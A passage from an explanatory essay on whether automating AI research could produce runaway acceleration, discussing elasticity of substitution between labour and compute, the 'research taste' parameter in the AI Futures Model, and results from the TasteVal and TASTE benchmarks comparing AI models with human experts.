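| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% | 8.7 times |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 3.2 times |

Cunningham and colleagues list all four rates among the existing estimates. The first two cover only pretraining, the initial stage of training, while the other two cover the whole development process. At the highest rate, a true fourfold gain would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

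The effect per point may also have increased over time, even though it averages 9%. If the first eight points had added nothing and the next eight had produced the entire fourfold gain, the recent effect would be 17% per point, above the central threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep rising, and the calculation doesn't include the stronger models released since Opus 4.8.

Another way to estimate the effect, using their formula, is to multiply γ by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. With r at 1 and γ at 0.3, that share must exceed about half. With γ at 0.15, even spending the whole budget on AI researchers would fall just short. AI companies haven't published this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that coding agents' share of its research computing had grown 100-fold in six months, but that growth figure doesn't show how large the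 share has become.

### One exchange rate or several

Converting capability into copies requires only the number of average researchers who could match someone slightly better than average, and the assumption that each further step in ability raises the equivalent number by the same percentage. It doesn't require believing that a crowd of average researchers could match a genius.

Suppose raising researchers' ability by one standard deviation speeds up research as much as tripling their number, which makes it 1.5 times as fast. Raising ability by ten standard deviations then makes research 58 times as fast, which is represented in the model as 59,000 times as many copies. These copies are only a unit for measuring ability, so the forecast can still be right if greater ability keeps speeding up research at the same rate, even though that many real copies might reach Trammell's ceiling on parallel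 work.

This defence doesn't apply to the real copies, which could duplicate work or wait for the same experiments. In Greenblatt's breakdown, a millionfold increase in effective compute brings a thousand times as many of them. In a model with one exchange rate and one λ, the value of real copies cannot fall while the value of ability stays constant.

The value of ability may not stay constant either. If the distribution of idea quality has a thin tail, each better researcher is worth more and more ordinary ones as the search goes on, and a fixed exchange rate would increasingly understate the value of ability. In Benjamin Jones's model of research tasks, the gains from better machines shrink, so a fixed rate would overstate it. Greenblatt also considers it plausible that returns to ability fall sharply just beyond the human range, even if they don't within it.

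Davidson and Houlden assume that a doubling of training efficiency is worth 2 doublings of the number of copies. Their median r is so close to the threshold for acceleration that a modest fall in this value, to below 1.67, would stop acceleration if their other assumptions stayed the same.

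## Research taste: getting more from each experiment

Davidson and Houlden express every improvement in AI researchers as an equivalent number of extra copies. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, thinks research taste is a much more natural unit. Research taste is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing conclusions.

The choice between better researchers and more researchers matters most when they share a fixed amount of equipment. If a bakery's only test oven is always full, adding bakers mostly lengthens the queue, but bakers who learn twice as much from each loaf still double the rate of discovery. Similarly, an AI company that automates its research without buying more chips could have thousands of times as many researchers but no more capacity for large experiments.

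### Can labour replace computing power?

Researchers in the queue can still be useful, for example by planning each experiment more carefully or finding ways to learn from smaller ones. How much this helps depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out what each range of σ implies for a company with fixed hardware whose AI can do all the research.

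| σ | Effect of adding researchers | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | They can replace computing power | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | They help, but less and less | λ × labour's share of research > β |
| Below 1 | They run into a ceiling | β < 0 |

A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as knowledge grows. Growth would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. So if σ is below 1, copying researchers is very unlikely to cause an explosion.

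One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, uses the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate is 2.58, which suggests that the two are good substitutes.

Their second estimate assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

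The data can't settle which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. The only available figure for how companies split their computing was a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which seriously weakens the second estimate. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, controlling for model size shouldn't have changed the answer.

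Both estimates also treat all labour as equally good. If researcher quality multiplies what a company learns from each experiment, improving it can keep raising the rate of discovery after adding researchers has stopped helping. The condition for an explosion is then κθ > β, even when σ is below 1.

### Taste as a multiplier

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses this structure. In the notation used here, with A as the efficiency of AI software,

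growth rate of A = taste × experiment throughput × A^(−β)

Throughput depends on coding labour and computing power, which are mild complements in the model (σ is about 0.87). Faster coding therefore helps less and less as computing power becomes the bottleneck for experiments. The model gives a very uncertain estimate of how much faster research would be with unlimited coding labour, with a 90% range from 2 times to about 200 times.

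Taste has no such ceiling within the human range. The median researcher at an AI company has a taste of 1, and the top researcher, about three standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by roughly 1.5. As AI software improves, AI researchers move up this scale at a steady rate, so their taste grows as a power of A. This is the assumption behind θ. Far above the human range, a cap slows the growth.

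Both the 3.7 and the shape of the curve are based largely on a survey of 12 people. Their answers implied about the same gain per standard deviation near the top as across the whole upper half, which fits an exponential curve. The speed at which AI climbs the scale was originally estimated by analogy with how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures.

The model averages research taste across a company's researchers, and AI replaces anyone it outperforms. This probably undervalues the best people. If three researchers in a thousand have a taste of 3.7, they contribute only about 1% of the company's total taste, but in practice they may decide what everyone else works on.

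### The taste-only singularity

In the model, a taste-only singularity would occur if, once AI does all the research, progress accelerated through better taste alone, with no further growth in computing power or coding ability. Taste enters with a κ of 1, so the condition is θ > β.

In the December 2025 version's median case, θ is about 0.25 and β about 0.32. Doubling the efficiency of AI software improves taste by 19%, but keeping up the same growth rate then takes 24% more research effort. Because taste improves by slightly less than that, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. Both parameters are uncertain, and successive doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. The other simulations can still reach superintelligence quickly, because the full model includes growing computing power.

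The curve has to hold far beyond the people in the survey. Someone nine standard deviations above the median is three times as far above it as the top researcher, so the model gives them a taste of 3.7 cubed, or about 50 before the cap. Nobody knows whether their ideas would be 50 times as valuable as the median researcher's. If each standard deviation beyond the third added only as much as the third did, their taste would be about 12. Taste would then rise with the logarithm of A, θ would fall towards zero, and a taste-only singularity could not last.

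Researchers may also need experiments to keep their taste up to date. Bakers learn which recipes are promising by baking, and some of that instinct stops being useful when they switch to a new kind of flour. If AI researchers' judgement also becomes outdated as the field advances, fixed computing power limits how fast their taste can improve, as well as how many of them can work.

Research can make very large gains without superhuman taste if computing power keeps growing. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out superhuman taste, and in most of its simulations research output is still 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035.

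### Measuring taste in units of computing power

Until recently, these models used judgement-based estimates of how good AI's research taste was and how fast it was improving. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this directly by giving AI models and human experts the same research problems and comparing how much computing power each needed to reach the same result. By this measure, a researcher who needs 10 hours of chip time to reach a result that took the expert 20 has twice the expert's taste.

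The eight tasks include selecting data for training a language model and making a model resistant to malicious prompts. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single high-end graphics chip and runs one experiment at a time. The person or model being tested only describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so programming skill can't make up for poor judgement.

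Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task after several hours of paid reading on the subject, and the best attempt became the standard. Twenty AI models released since 2023 each made six attempts per task. The table shows some of the results. The final score is the improvement over a crude starting solution.

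| Researcher | Efficiency in using computing power (expert = 1) | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% range 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost about $280 each, compared with $9,100 for the experts. Results varied enormously between tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any one model's score. Efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (range 1.7 to 5.0 months).

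Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, efficiency rose eightfold while the final score rose by 63%.

The two trends are compatible because improvements get harder to find during each attempt. By the end, a slightly better score can take many extra hours of computing, so a model that reaches it early looks far more efficient. Efficiency is the more suitable measure for growth models because they already account for the rising difficulty of ideas through β, and using final scores would count that difficulty twice.

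Efficiency also fits the model's equation because each attempt uses one chip. Doubling research taste halves the time needed to reach the same result. Doubling the number of chips might help less, since it allows more experiments at once but no more rounds of learning from them.

### What the models did well and badly

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of the submissions with the existing literature. It classed none as an invention, which required at least one new component. Most of the weaker submissions tuned a known recipe, while most of the stronger ones combined known components. A further check of about 1,600 experiments, including failures, from the best attempts also found no inventions.

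This is weaker evidence against AI than it may appear, because the human experts didn't invent anything in the test either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified a known component. A 40-hour optimization task may offer little reason to invent. But the evidence still leaves open whether progress would continue at the same pace if research came to depend on new ideas.

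The experts remained better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result can save the computing power needed to run it, so Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments. Their baseline was a simple guess that each score would match the previous one. The best models have closed about half the gap between the baseline's accuracy and the best accuracy that random variation allows. At the current rate, models would not close 90% of the gap until about 2030. This part of taste seems to be improving much more slowly than the headline trend.

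More thinking can partly replace computing power for experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working while its experiments ran, instead of waiting, it became 1.38 times as efficient at 53% higher cost. The range for that gain, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. Still, the result suggests how labour and computing power could be partial substitutes, as in Whitfill and Wu's first estimate.

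The tasks give researchers a reliable score after each experiment, which real research seldom does. On versions of four tasks that withheld the score and the scoring method, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts did not attempt the harder versions, so the lower figures understate how well the models would compare with people under equal conditions. Since both models lost about half their efficiency or a little more, the trend might be similar in messier research, but at a lower level.

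### From 51% to 88%

The AI Futures Project revised its model in August 2026, after seeing early results from TasteVal. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the model, raised his estimate of the top researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4 and his estimate of the rate at which AI taste improves by about 10%. If the model's other median values from December still held, each doubling of research speed would take about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20% longer. With the higher estimates of another co-author, Brendan Halstead, each would take about 8% less time than the last. Modest disagreements about taste are therefore enough to change whether successive doublings get faster or slower in the median case. The revised model also simulates the training that each new system needs before it can use better software, which slows the explosion somewhat.

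Jaffe and Sherburn then put their final result into the model, using the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its authors. His values imply that taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while TasteVal's recent trend is a doubling every 4.6 points. Switching to TasteVal's trend raises the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

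They describe this as a naive extrapolation. It assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue, that it applies to research on far larger machines, and that every other part of taste improves just as fast. The trend's 95% range is also wide, from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling. It includes Kokotajlo's original value, so the data don't rule out the 51%.

Some biases could make the forecast too cautious. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to get the best performance from each model, and AI companies may not yet be training their systems for taste. Spending as much on a model's attempt as on an expert's could also improve the model's results considerably.

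Taste would also add to the gains that Cunningham and colleagues counted when they estimated how much each index point speeds up research. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that, with this addition, progress in a fully automated company could sustain itself for most of the plausible range of γ, the value of capability measured in copies. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress could sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and only if experiments took less than about 30% of spending.

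### Judging proposals before anyone runs them

TasteVal gives the researcher a problem to solve, but taste also includes deciding which problems are worth solving. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, came closer to testing this. The task in their benchmark is to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, as judged by experienced safety researchers.

An AI model wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that researchers felt strongly about and in which the two scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs.

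Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree on 77%. Almost every other model was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. So models with greater general capability didn't reliably agree more with the researchers here.

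A model that guesses on all 92 pairs will usually score between about 40% and 60%. The benchmark can therefore show that models agree with researchers less than researchers agree with each other, but it can't reliably rank the models. A low score could be bad luck, or the model could be consistently giving weight to something that researchers do not.

Baig and colleagues found signs of such a habit. When two proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. Fable 5 agreed with researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it agreed with them on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

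The human figure also depends on discussion and on which pairs are counted. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% among those with strong confidence, and 77% once close calls were removed. The models did not discuss the proposals with anyone. A fair summary is that the models do worse than researchers who have talked a proposal over, on the pairs where researchers tend to agree.

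### Why the two results can both be right

Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE but was slightly more efficient than the best human attempts on TasteVal, so the difference between the two tests' results doesn't come from testing different models.

The tests measure different skills. In TasteVal, a model runs a series of experiments and can recover from a bad idea after seeing the next score. In TASTE, it has to judge a whole project in advance, with no results to learn from. Developers can train models far more easily on tasks with automatic scores than on such judgements, so we would expect a gap between the two skills. Models were also less efficient when they couldn't see their TasteVal scores, which is consistent with this explanation.

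TasteVal also checks answers against what worked, whereas TASTE checks them against what researchers prefer. A model with better judgement than the researchers would therefore lose points on TASTE whenever it disagreed with them. Nobody carried out the 92 pairs of proposals to see which proposal in each pair was better, so a low score could reflect poor taste or merely unusual taste. Researchers agreed with each other at a near-chance rate before discussion, which suggests that people find such judgements hard too.

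Whether taste reaches the explosion threshold depends crucially on how the two kinds of taste combine. Suppose overall taste doubles when both double, but rises by only 41% when just one does. If skill at experiments doubles every 4.6 index points and skill at choosing problems doesn't improve, overall taste doubles every 9.2 points. That is slower than Kokotajlo assumed before TasteVal, so the chance of a taste-only singularity would be below 51% instead of 88%.

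A company could let its best people choose which problems to work on, since a few good decisions can direct many experiments. This would work well at first, but if AI researchers finished each project ten times as fast, those people would have to choose new projects ten times as often, and eventually their attention would become as scarce as computing power.
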